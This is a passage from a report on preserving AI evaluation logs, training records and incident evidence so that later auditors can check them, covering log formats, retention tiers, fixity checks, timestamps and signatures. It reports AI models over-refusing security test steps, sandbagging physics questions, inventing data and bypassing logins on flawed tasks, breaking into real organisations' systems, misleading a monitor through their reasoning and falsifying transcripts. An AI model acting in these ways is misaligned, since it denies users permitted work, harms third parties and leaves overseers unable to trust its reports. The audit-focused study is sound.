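A refusal can look the same as a failure in the scores. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation that ran 40 cybersecurity tasks ten times each and produced unexpectedly low scores. The transcripts showed that the model had refused key steps as too dangerous or given up halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others. Someone who gets round the refusals may have a far more capable model than the scores suggest.

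The auditor would also want to know whether the model recognised the test, since a model that does may behave differently. Dubois and colleagues describe a harmfulness test in which error messages showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark", which researchers noticed only later. Kirgis and colleagues cite an evaluation in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should get physics questions wrong on purpose, because doing too well would bring a penalty. The auditor can count transcripts with reasoning like this and compare their success rates with those of other attempts at the same tasks. The auditor cannot correct the score, though, and a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. Later methods may detect signs that current ones miss, so the transcripts themselves are worth keeping, not only the results of a 2026 scan.

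Regrading also requires the grader's instructions, its input and its verdicts, especially if the grader was a model that its provider has since retired.

### What current log formats hold

Inspect, free evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can record nearly all the technical details of the example. UK AISI's reference page for the logs, *inspect_ai.log*, lists well over a hundred fields, including the task version, the sampling settings, the versions of installed software packages and the commit. Another field records whether the code had uncommitted changes. If it did, the commit doesn't fully identify what ran. For each of the 2,000 attempts, the log can hold the input, the reference answer, the conversation, tool calls, scores, errors and any limit that cut the attempt short.

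When someone excludes an attempt by invalidating it, the log can also record their name, the time and the reason. UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that when a reviewer corrects a score with the editing function, the original value stays in the history.

Most of the gaps are things the log refers to but does not contain. A commit identifies code in a separate repository and is useless if that repository disappears. The log also describes the practice computer system the model worked in but does not include a working copy. By default, Inspect saves the raw request and response for only the first few calls to each model, plus any errors. It still logs the conversation, but an auditor who suspects that the provider received something different can check only those calls. Developers can save every call by changing one setting, and they should do so for tests used to decide whether to release a model.

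Inspect has no dedicated field for a release threshold or a decision, though a developer could put both in its free-form metadata. According to UK AISI's release notes, the software could read a truncated log as an empty one without raising an error until a fix in late 2026.

Every Eval Ever, from the EvalEval Coalition of AI evaluation researchers, is a shared format for results from any evaluation software or published paper. Each record covers who produced the result, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, and the scores. An optional companion file holds individual prompts and outputs. The format also records whether a high score is good, so that someone who finds a score of 0.31 in an old file can tell whether it is a good result, as it would be on a test of toxic language, or a poor one, as it would be on a coding test. Contributors can't overwrite an accepted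 record, so they publish corrections separately.

Batzner and colleagues required only a few fields so that old and incomplete results could be included. That is sensible for a shared database, but a record can meet the format's requirements and still give an auditor little more than the headline score. In EvalEval's *Review summary* of an early version, reviewers point out that the format had no flag for totals across a suite of tests, and ask how to record systems that pass work between several models. For the 41 percent example, the Inspect logs would be the evidence, and an Every Eval Ever record would be the catalogue entry that helps people find them.

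*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces another format, OpenEval, which stores the original text of each question separately from the version the model received. This is worth copying because evaluation software often adds instructions or examples to a question, and these additions can change the score. The OpenEval archive already holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models, so keeping this much detail is practical.

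### How much evaluators report today

Evaluators do not always fill in the fields for this information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined 50,461 published results, each for one model on one measure of one test, and found that 96.5 percent lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. The standard was low, since for ordinary tests it required only the temperature and the maximum output length, not the hardware or the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). For tests of agents, which act through tools over many steps, it also required the evaluation plan and its limits, and no result included either.

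In 180 cases where a developer and an independent tester both reported on the same model and test, the independent testers supplied an average of 16.6 percent of the basic settings and the developers supplied none. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent limit, and without the settings a reader can't tell which score to believe.

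These figures cover only what people published, and a developer that published only a score may have complete logs on its own servers. An auditor with access to those servers would have much more to work with than the study suggests. But if the company closes and nobody saves its files, the published version may be all that survives.

Reruns show why complete records are useful. Batzner and colleagues repeated 14 tests from HELM, a public evaluation suite, on three models and compared the results question by question with the official ones. On one test, the two sets had no questions in common because newer data-processing software had reordered the source data, so the same selection procedure picked different examples. On another, the official outputs for the model Pythia were blank and had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. On a test of factual recall, about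 92 percent of the scores matched, and ordinary random variation could explain the rest.

In the Pythia case, the official zero came from a fault in running the model, and only the saved outputs revealed it. The researchers could not always find the exact cause of a mismatch when details of how the model was served were missing.

Poor logging extends beyond language models. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) studied 85 machine learning projects on GitHub and found that developers did not log measures of fairness, privacy or explainability. The follow-up survey drew only 22 responses, so it is weak evidence of why developers left these measures out.

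### Choosing what to discard

Archivists use the term "appraisal" for deciding which records to keep. In the 1950s, Theodore Schellenberg of the US National Archives distinguished between a record's value to the office that made it and its later value to everyone else. Goddard's reviewers considered only the first kind of value when they gave up the Apollo tapes.

Storage cost is a weak reason to discard text. Suppose each of the 2,000 transcripts ran to 2.5 million tokens, the limit that Dubois and colleagues set for theirs. At four characters a token, each transcript would take up 10 megabytes, and the full set 20 gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing three copies for twenty years would cost less than $300. Logs can grow much larger when software saves the whole conversation again at every step, but UK AISI found that removing the duplicates and improving compression typically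 shrank agent logs about tenfold.

People's time costs far more than storage. Someone has to write explanations for outsiders, keep the practice systems working, and check transcripts for personal data and attack methods. Keeping everything also makes the important files harder to find. It would make sense to match the effort to how much depended on each evaluation.

| Consequence | Which evaluations | What to keep |
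|---|---|---|
| High | Any that a release decision relied on, any within two standard errors of a threshold, and any connected with a later incident | Every record in the first table, a working copy of the test environment, and an explanation that an outsider has tried out |
| Medium | Other completed evaluations, including routine ones that found nothing | Full logs, task files and grading instructions, but no working environment |
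| Low | Debugging and trial runs | Date, purpose, settings, score and reason for stopping; transcripts for two years, then a random 5 percent |

The 41 percent result belongs in the top row even if no memo cites it, because it is 1.3 standard errors from the threshold. With the mistaken standard error of 1.1 points, it would appear more than three standard errors away, and the developer might file it with the routine tests.

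Wherever possible, developers should assign an evaluation's retention level before they see its score. They could raise the level later but never lower it, since otherwise they could downgrade evaluations with embarrassing results. Each trial run should have at least a permanent entry in the list, so that readers can tell how many configurations the developer tried before choosing one.

The scheme's obvious weakness is that consequences are hard to predict. A trial run that everyone ignored may contain the first sign of behaviour that causes an accident years later. Keeping a random 5 percent of transcripts reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. If the behaviour appeared in 100 trial transcripts, there is a better than 99 percent chance that the sample includes at least one of them. If it appeared in only three, the chance is about 14 percent. A developer worried about rare behaviour should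 keep more, and can probably afford the storage.

### Archiving test questions without training on them

If a model's training data includes the questions from a test, its score may reflect memory more than ability. The International Network therefore suggests keeping questions or answers private. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. An archive seems to work against these precautions because it holds the material that developers should keep out of their models' training data.

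Deleting the questions after the test would be worse. The auditor in the example found twelve broken tasks only because the task files had been kept. Anyone checking whether a model had trained on the questions also needs their exact wording to search the training data.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues for publishing questions and responses whenever law and ethics allow, because outsiders otherwise can't check whether a test measures what it claims to. This is persuasive for tests of general knowledge but less so for safety tests, because a developer may have only a few good ones and some questions are dangerous to publish. Partnership on AI's *3.4.2.3 Evaluation*, part of an older guide to documenting machine learning, also warns that publishing evaluation details can make a system easier to manipulate.

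An archive can keep a test without publishing it. The developer can deposit a sealed copy when the test is run and publish only a description and a hash. The archive can then open the copy once evaluators have stopped using the test. Tests of AI systems tend to become too easy within a few years, so most copies would not need to stay sealed for long. If later tests reuse a test's questions or follow the same template, the archive should keep the copy sealed until those tests are no longer used either.

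Transcripts need the same protection, because they contain the questions and often the answers. They may also teach a model what tests look like, even if later tests use different questions. A leak is probably most likely to happen within the developer's own organization, where a team collecting training data could accidentally include old evaluation logs from a shared server. Keeping the archive on a system that the training team can't read would prevent most such accidents. Many test writers also put a unique string of characters in each file so that developers can filter the file out of training data, but this works only if developers do the filtering.

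An outside testing company may refuse to show its private questions to the developer, and the developer may refuse to hand over its internal settings. Each then keeps half of the record, much as one institution kept the Lunar Orbiter tapes while Nancy Evans kept the drives needed to read them. The contract for the test is the natural place to require both to deposit their halves with the same archive, because neither has much reason to do so after the results are in.

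## What to keep from training and from incidents

An evaluation file shows what a model did in a test, but the reason usually lies in its training. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one of its 2026 models. The first was trained partly on deliberately impossible tasks and was rewarded on them only if it accepted failure. The second was trained without those tasks. It did slightly worse on tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends, though the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. After the model broke into outside computer systems during a test, Anthropic reviewed the choice and concluded that dropping the tasks had been a mistake.

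An auditor could not learn any of this from the finished weights, which contain no record of a rejected version. The auditor would also need the training settings, because the second version also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions. Without those settings, an auditor who knew about the missing tasks would blame them for the whole difference.

### Records that explain how a model came to be

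A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Its developer then trains it on examples of good answers and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. To check the text collection, an auditor needs the list of sources and the filters, which are programs that remove unwanted material. If a developer says it removed instructions for making pathogens, an auditor could check that claim using the filter's code, a count of the documents it removed and a sample of those it let through, even if the developer could not keep the whole collection.

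The code and settings describe the planned run, but long runs rarely go to plan. Engineers restart from an earlier checkpoint after a fault, skip bad data or change a reward partway through. A log of when each intervention happened, what changed, who made the change and why may be the only record of how the run actually went.

Reward definitions matter because a model learns what the scoring program rewards, which may differ from what the developer wanted. When Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training records, it found computer tasks that a flaw had made impossible to solve as intended. The model sometimes invented data or tried to get round logins, and reasoned that this was fine because the website was only a simulation. Anthropic has since repaired or removed many of these tasks, which helps the next model, but the archive should keep the broken versions so that auditors can see what Mythos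 5 trained on.

Checkpoints are copies of a model's weights that developers save during training. At two bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes. If storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month, keeping three copies of one checkpoint for twenty years would cost about $29,000, and doing the same for a thousand checkpoints would cost about $29 million. A developer could keep only the checkpoints from the start and end of each training stage, plus any from which it trained more than one version.

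Anthropic's investigation used such a branching point, a checkpoint from midway through reinforcement learning. It compared the released Mythos 5 with another branch trained from the same checkpoint on a wider set of tasks like the ones Anthropic had dropped. Graders scored all three models from 1 (best) to 10 for biased reasoning, meaning a habit of finding convenient grounds to carry on. The midway checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the other branch 2.8. The test was small, and nobody could repeat or extend it without the midway checkpoint.

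The archive should also hold the model's lineage, a list of the earlier models that supplied its starting weights, its training examples or the grades on its work, and the behaviour rules in force at the time. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, in October 2026. An auditor who found only the new version would judge a model from that summer by rules its trainers had never seen. Each version should be kept with the dates it applied and a list of the models it governed.

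### Datasheets, model cards and parts lists

Several formats for describing data and models already exist. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, in which the makers of a dataset answer questions about why and how they built it. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which briefly summarize a model's intended uses, test results and limits. An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software packages in a product. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend all three for recording where a model came from.

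NIST is working on a standard that would cover both datasets and models. Its *Extended Outline* (2025) recommended that developers fill in every field of its templates. But the full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, July 2026), requires only that a model's documentation identify the model. It recommends a description of the developer's governance and leaves the other fields optional, including training and evaluation. A page with only a model's exact name and version could conform to the basic template, though the draft also offers a more detailed default version with more requirements.

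NIST took comments until 16 September 2026 and said the next revision might be final. The document then goes to the American committee that takes part in ISO's work on AI. Any resulting standard would be voluntary.

| Format | What it describes | What a reader in 2046 would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Why and how someone built a dataset, and who maintains it | The filters' code, a sample of the data, and how the data entered a particular training run |
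| Model card | Intended uses, test results, known limits | Reward definitions, changes during the run, rejected versions |
| AI bill of materials | Components, versions and suppliers | The components themselves, and why the developer chose them |
| NIST's 2026 draft | Up to eight broad topics for a model and seven for a dataset | Whatever the developer left out as optional or unfit for the public, and the safeguards around the model |

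All four describe things they don't contain. A bill of materials may name version 4.2 of a dataset, which is enough to fetch it in 2026 but not if the supplier later closes and version 4.2 is lost.

The NIST draft is also a guide to public documentation, and its advice suits somebody choosing a model today. It recommends that developers leave out proprietary information and keep documentation up to date with the newest version. For older documentation, it recommends only that they consider whether and how to store it. An auditor needs the old documentation as evidence of what the developer told people at the time, and an update that overwrites it destroys that evidence.

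In the draft, "model" means only the architecture and weights. It excludes the filters that block dangerous answers and the tools and instructions that turn a model into a product. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that documentation of whole systems is less mature, and they left it to future work. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the American digital-rights group had asked for clearer guidance on whole systems. Leaving them out is reasonable for a standard that needs wide agreement, but a release decision often depends more on the safeguards than on the model.

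Adapting the draft for archives would take fairly little effort, because anyone may write a "profile", an add-on that makes optional fields required and adds new ones. A profile for long-term records could require the training and evaluation fields, the date of every revision, and the name of whoever holds the fuller internal file. It could also require the reasons for design decisions. The owners of early American nuclear plants received thorough descriptions of what their suppliers had built but not explanations of why, and that omission cost them millions of dollars. The draft has a field for the observations behind a design decision, but it is also optional.

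### What disappears first after an incident

Developers can plan their training records in advance, but investigators have to work with whatever evidence remains after an incident, and some of it lasts less than a second. Computer forensics has a long-standing rule, called the order of volatility, that investigators should collect the shortest-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt it to AI systems in nine layers.

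| Layer | Evidence | What it takes to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calculations in the memory of the AI chips | Special recording set up beforehand; recovery is mostly out of reach |
| 2 | The full text the model received, with its instructions and any retrieved documents | Logging at the moment of the request |
| 3 | Messages and tool calls in transit | A network recorder that is already running |
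| 4 | The server's working memory | A copy of the memory, which current tools read poorly |
| 5 | Logs of requests and responses | Someone must have switched logging on |
| 6 | The document store that the system searches for its answers | A dated copy, made before anyone edits the store |
| 7 | The agent's saved actions and memory | Agent software that records them |
| 8 | Weights and checkpoints | Cooperation from whoever holds them |
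| 9 | Training data and history | Cooperation from the original developer |

Investigators' access determines how far down this list they can go. With white-box access, they have the weights, the training data and the process that produced the model. With grey-box access, they have the logs, prompts, document store and action traces of a system in use, but not the model's internals. With black-box access, they see only the system's inputs and outputs.

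Dehghantanha and Homayoun invent a case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product over several weeks. The firm has grey-box access. It collects its serving logs, the prompts, the customers' histories, the document store, the tool calls and the logs of the policy checks meant to stop bad transactions. The model's provider can add the weights, the fine-tuning data and the training settings. A regulator starts with the harmful outputs people reported and has to ask for everything else.

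Each then preserves what it has. The provider copies and signs the weights and the fine-tuning data. The firm freezes its document store and exports the traces with hashes and timestamps. The regulator saves transcripts and the version number that the service reported, and later learns that the provider has already updated the model. The regulator can no longer test the model that caused the harm, and the version number is its only evidence of which model that was. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "model version attestation", a verifiable record that ties an output to the exact model, settings and documents behind it, but no standard method for it exists yet.

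The three parties reach different conclusions because they hold different records. The provider concludes with high confidence that the steering came from poisoned fine-tuning examples. The firm shows that a suspect document in its store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the policy checks ran as configured, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The regulator can show a pattern of harm but can't tell whether it came from the model or from its inputs.

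The firm's frozen store shows the documents only as they were on the day of the copy. In an incident lasting weeks, someone may have corrected the crucial document two weeks before that day. Saving the full text that the model received with each request (layer 2) would fix this, because that text includes the passages the assistant retrieved. It would also make the later dispute about inputs much easier to settle.

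Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that, for the people hurt by an incident, the evidence most likely to explain it is often the hardest to get. They also admit that nobody has tried their workflow on a set of real investigations.

The table's order makes sense for the first days of an investigation, but over twenty years it could partly reverse. Once someone has saved a log, it is a small text file that costs almost nothing to keep. Weights and training data last only while a company pays for a great deal of storage, and a failing company may stop paying for that first. So an archive should not assume the bottom layers are safe just because they come last.

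### How Anthropic reconstructed four break-ins

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model got into the systems of real organisations. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The earliest case dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of the report had noticed nothing.

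A fourth case, from January, turned up in August. The first search had used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts and had missed a batch, which staff found while gathering files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software checked them for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million to a Claude model, which found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

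The January transcripts had sat in storage for about seven months as ordinary test logs. A rule that preserves evidence once an incident begins would not have saved them, because nobody knew an incident had occurred. Ordinary logs therefore have to be kept long enough for someone to think of the right question. A simple list of every run and its network settings might also have spared Anthropic the second search.

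In its first account, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because the models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated. In September, it changed its mind, finding biased reasoning and recklessness. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their statements.

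Three kinds of record made the second account possible. The transcripts contained the models' written reasoning alongside every action and every response from the outside systems. Investigators showed the responses that Mythos 5 had received, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79 percent of them to be evidence of a real system, while the model had clearly said so about only 1 percent during the incident.

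This experiment also needed the second kind of record, a model that could still be run, so that investigators could restart an incident from a chosen point and change a detail. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's. In unaltered replays, it accessed the company's system 69 percent of the time. Adding proof that the company was a real, long-established business barely changed the rate, to 67 percent. A notice forbidding access cut it to 23 percent, and a direct message from the operator cut it to zero. The model's conduct seems to have depended much more on whether it thought it had permission than on whether it thought the target was real.

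Replays also corrected an overly favourable impression of one model. The unreleased research model had stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real, and in July Anthropic took some encouragement from that. When investigators reran the model from the same point, it backed off only about 5 percent of the time. A transcript records only one run, and investigators can't do more runs once the model is gone.

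The third kind was training records, meaning the checkpoints and logged training attempts described above. They narrowed the possible causes but did not identify one. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2 to 3 percent of Mythos 5's training attempts but did not become more common as training went on, so the rewards probably did not reinforce biased reasoning directly.

Anthropic could not find a single root cause or establish what the models believed, and its own researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13 percent of answers to follow-up questions and in 27 percent when the question promised that no operator would read the reply. Tools that try to read a model's internal state gave only weak hints, whereas in the invented financial case white-box access led to a confident answer. Some of the main questions stayed open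 even though Anthropic had the weights, transcripts, checkpoints and staff within months of the events, so an auditor in 2046 should expect fewer answers.

The case also suggests that an incident file should include any summaries the model received during the run. Mythos 5's run was so long that the software twice replaced the earlier conversation with a summary. After the second summary, the share of answers admitting possible harm jumped from near zero to about 40 percent. Anyone replaying such a run needs the summaries because the model was no longer working from the original conversation.

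The other detail to keep is which parts of a transcript are reasoning and which are actions. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. Future auditors will probably use AI to read old transcripts, and they should be able to run it with and without the reasoning.

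Logs that look complete can still be misleading. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in the OpenAI incident, some activity was missing from the logs, investigators had to reconstruct timestamps, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts examined.

### Public databases and internal files

Most people who look into an AI incident will never see files like Anthropic's and will start from a public collection such as the AI Incident Database, which builds its entries mostly from news reports. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, which proposes a framework for such investigations, objects that reporting based on public data leaves out an agent's reasoning and browsing history. It asks for activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and details of the tools the agent used.

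Public databases also miss incidents that nobody outside the company notices. Before 30 July, none could have listed the Anthropic cases, the oldest of which was by then six months old. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR had extensive non-public information from four large developers.

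Internal files also have gaps. A developer can see what its model did in an incident but may never learn how it harmed a customer. The developer also decides what to search for and what to delete. Public entries are less detailed, but the developer can't quietly remove them.

The difference is largest for near misses, where something went wrong without doing harm. In the January incident, the model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to quit the task, but a misconfiguration in the test software prevented it. If the quit command had worked, the run would probably have ended harmlessly, and any sign of the open internet connection would have stayed in Anthropic's own files.

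## Keeping files intact and proving they are unaltered

If only the developer recorded a near miss, an auditor in 2046 needs the developer's files to have survived and needs a reason to believe that nobody has changed them. Extra copies help the files survive but give the auditor little reason to trust them, because a developer can alter three copies almost as easily as one.

### How files decay

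The physical marks that store bits fade over time. Magnetised spots on a disk or tape weaken, and the cells of a solid-state drive leak charge. A faulty controller also sometimes writes good data in the wrong place. The drive often reports an error, but sometimes it returns wrong data without warning, and nobody notices until someone opens the file.

One wrong bit in a plain-text transcript changes a single letter, but in a compressed file it can corrupt everything that follows. In a model's weights, the effect depends on which bit is wrong. Many developers store weights in a two-byte format called bfloat16, where changing the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸. A single weight changed this way may make the model useless.

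Archives guard against decay with fixity checks. When a file arrives, the archive computes its hash and stores the hash separately. Software then rereads each copy regularly, perhaps every month, and compares its hash with the stored one. If a copy no longer matches, the archive replaces it with a duplicate of one that does. A single good copy is enough for this repair because the stored hash shows which copy is intact, whereas an archive without the hash would have to guess between two differing copies.

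The developer should compute a hash of each log file when the test software writes it, and send the hashes to the archive with the files. If the archive computes the first hashes on arrival, later checks won't detect any damage that happened on the way.

Storage companies also run their own checks. The Library of Congress' *Suggested Background Reading* (2025), a list for a storage meeting, includes Amazon's announcement of default integrity protections for its S3 service. These protections are worth having, but they won't catch a file replaced by someone with a valid password. An archive also has to budget for its own checks, since some of the cheapest storage services charge for reading files back.

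### Three copies and one unpaid bill

Suppose an archive keeps three copies of a file, each with a 2 percent chance of failing in any year, and the failures are independent. The archive checks and repairs the copies every month, so it loses the file only if all three fail in the same month. Over 30 years, or 360 months, the chance of that is

360 × (0.02 / 12)³ ≈ 0.0000017

or about 2 in a million.

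Now suppose that all three copies sit in one cloud account, and that each year there is a 0.5 percent chance of something destroying the whole account. The company might stop paying the bill, or the one administrator who can delete everything might do so by mistake. The chance of losing the file becomes

1 − 0.995³⁰ ≈ 0.14

or 14 percent, which is worse than keeping three independent copies and never checking them.

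| Arrangement | Chance of losing the file in 30 years |
|---|---|
| One copy, never replaced | 45% |
| Three independent copies, never checked | 9% |
| Three independent copies, checked yearly | 1 in 4,200 |
| Three independent copies, checked monthly | 2 in a million |
| Three copies in one account, checked monthly | 14% |
| Two copies in that account and one elsewhere, checked monthly | 1 in 4,000 |

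Adding a fourth copy in the same account would barely change the 14 percent, but moving one of the existing three elsewhere would cut it by a factor of more than 500. Two data centres that share a password count as one location, so the moved copy has to be with a different company, under a different administrator and a different source of funding.

The last row also depends on somebody noticing the loss of the account within a month and making new copies. If the account disappeared because the developer went bankrupt, there may be nobody to do so, and the only remaining copy would have a 2 percent chance of being lost each year. This is one reason the choice of custodian matters.

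The assumed 2 percent is reasonable for a single disk. In 2007, Bianca Schroeder and Garth Gibson studied replacement records from large computer installations and found that operators commonly replaced a few percent of their disks each year, far more than the manufacturers' data sheets implied. The replacements also came in clusters. In 2008, Lakshmi Bairavasundaram and colleagues found that silent corruption on different disks in the same storage system was also not independent. So 2 in a million is a best case, and it excludes losses from other causes, such as an unpaid bill.

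Two other items on the Library of Congress list illustrate the difference between losing files to ordinary decay and losing several copies to a shared cause. One is a news report that the music industry's hard drives from the 1990s are failing, and the other is the British Library's review of a cyberattack on its own systems. Making fresh copies solves the problem of failing drives. But an attacker inside a network may be able to reach every copy connected to it, so at least one copy should be offline or in an account that the archive's everyday passwords can't open.

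### Paying for storage indefinitely

The trillion-weight model from the checkpoint example takes up 2 terabytes (TB). A hundred evaluations the size of the 41 percent example, at 20 gigabytes each, add another 2 TB. If the developer trained on 20 trillion tokens of text, at about four bytes each, the text adds 80 TB, and images or video would multiply that.

An archive that can't count on a yearly budget can ask for an endowment, a single sum that it invests to cover the cost for good. Let C be the first year's cost, r the yearly return on the investment after inflation, and d the rate at which storage prices fall each year, also after inflation. Each year's bill is (1 − d) times the previous one, and money set aside for it earns r in the meantime. Adding up all the future bills gives

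E = C × (1 + r) / (r + d)

The endowment must be 8.5 times the first year's bill if it earns 2 percent a year and storage prices fall 10 percent a year. If prices never fall, it must be 51 times that bill. The table is based on three copies at two cents per gigabyte a month.

| Material | Size | First year | Endowment, prices fall 10% a year | Endowment, prices never fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 TB | $1,440 | $12,000 | $73,000 |
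| Transcripts of 100 evaluations | 2 TB | $1,440 | $12,000 | $73,000 |
| Training text | 80 TB | $57,600 | $490,000 | $2.9 million |

All of these figures rise and fall with the price, so an archive should replace the two cents with its own supplier's current quote.

The effect of the 2026 hardware shortage on the archive's budget depends on whether storage prices resume their long fall. If the shortage doubled prices for three years and they then returned to their old path, the endowment for the weights would rise from about $12,000 to $16,000, which is manageable. If the shortage marked the end of the long fall, the archive would need six times as much money. Nobody can tell yet which case is closer to the truth, so an archive that raises its endowment now should assume a d well below the historical rate.

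Even the pessimistic figures are small for a company that can train such a model. Staff cost more, because their pay won't fall by 10 percent every year. Paying a part-time archivist $30,000 a year, with raises that only match inflation, takes an endowment of $1.53 million.

### Fixing the date and the author

In 2046, a developer could give the auditor a results file with any date typed into it. To rule that out, the developer has to create evidence of the file's date in 2026 that nobody could create later.

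The simplest option is a hash commitment. The developer computes the file's hash and publishes it in a record that many others will keep, such as a newspaper or a regulator's register, while the file stays private. If an auditor recomputes the hash in 2046 and gets the same number, the file existed in its current form when the hash was published, because nobody knows how to make a different file with the same hash using a good modern hash function.

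If a file is short or predictable, an outsider may be able to guess its contents and use its hash to confirm the guess. For example, a success rate given as a percentage with one decimal place has only 1,001 possible values, so an outsider could hash all of them and see which one matches the file's hash. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it, and must then keep the number as part of the file.

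One published hash can cover thousands of files. The developer hashes each of the 2,000 transcripts, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash is left. The developer can later prove that a transcript belonged to the set by showing it along with at most 11 hashes, one for each level of this hash tree. A court could check a single transcript this way without seeing the other 1,999.

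A hash doesn't identify who made it, so the developer also adds a digital signature. The developer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software makes the signature from the private key and the file's hash, and anyone can check it with the public key. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key approved exactly this file. A company called a certificate authority confirms whose key it is.

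The signature still doesn't prove the date, because the developer could sign a file in 2031 and write 2026 on it. A trusted timestamp solves this problem. *Aca 2.0* (2014), a question-and-answer paper that discusses long-lived signatures, cites the internet standard for timestamps, RFC 3161. The developer sends only the file's hash, not the file itself, to a time-stamping authority, which adds the time and signs the two together.

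An auditor then has to trust the authority not to backdate anything. *Enabling the Long-Term Archival of Signed Documents through Time Stamping* describes a way to reduce the trust required. The authority links its records so that each one depends on the records before it, and groups them into consecutive rounds. The links establish only the order of the documents, but the start and end of each round give a range of dates for the documents in it.

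An append-only log uses the same idea by including in each new entry the hash of the entry before it. Outsiders regularly save the latest hash. If the log's operator rewrites an entry from 2026, every later hash changes and will no longer match the ones outsiders saved. The operator could still keep two versions of the log and show them to different people, so the outsiders have to compare their saved hashes from time to time.

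### Who has held the file

A chain of custody records who held a file in the years between its timestamp and its audit. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe the usual routine for digital evidence, which is to compute a hash on acquisition, store the file where nobody can change it, and log every transfer. At each transfer, both sides should sign for the same hash. Such a log would have settled where the Lunar Orbiter tapes were in the 1970s.

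When an archive converts a database to a newer format, the new file has a new hash, and an auditor who has only the new file can't connect it to the hash from 2026. The log therefore needs both hashes, the name and version of the conversion program, and the name of whoever ran it. Keeping the original file as well lets the auditor repeat the conversion.

Some AI evidence changes too often for a single hash to verify it. An agent's memory grows as it works, and a company edits the documents its assistant searches. Dehghantanha and Homayoun regard custody of such changing material as an unsolved problem. Recording every edit in an append-only log would partly solve it by letting an investigator rebuild the document store as it was at any given minute. Daily snapshots cost less but miss anything added and removed between snapshots.

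### Why signatures go stale

In March 1999, the web browser Netscape 4.51 came with a public key from E-Certify, a Canadian certificate authority that closed long ago. The key used RSA, a signature method that relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is the public key. Anyone who finds them can work out the private key. E-Certify's public key was only 512 bits long, and *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* (McPherrin, 2026) describes factoring it for fun on a home computer.

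McPherrin can now sign anything in E-Certify's name. If an archive holds a document with an E-Certify signature dated 1999 and no other evidence, the signature will still check as "valid". But that result no longer proves that E-Certify signed the document in 1999, because McPherrin could have made the signature last week.

Longer RSA keys stay secure for longer, but the size of key that can be broken keeps growing. In September 2026, Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published the factors of an 896-bit challenge number, found with the help of Anthropic's Claude. It was the second record in 16 days, according to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Before those two, the record had stood since February 2020. Claude helped by adapting existing factoring software to run on graphics chips (GPUs), as Eisele (2026) explains in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* The factoring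 took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (a GPU-year is one chip running for a year).

For the best method that anyone has published for ordinary computers, the work needed to factor a number N grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

*Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous website that tracks factoring records, uses this formula to estimate that breaking a 1,024-bit key would take about 30 times the work of breaking RSA-896. That is some 900 GPU-years, or a little over five months on 2,048 chips, which many organisations could afford. A 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum today, would take about 35 billion times the work of RSA-896. These ratios are rough because the formula leaves out practical obstacles such as memory, but no plausible correction would make it feasible to break a 2,048-bit key with this method.

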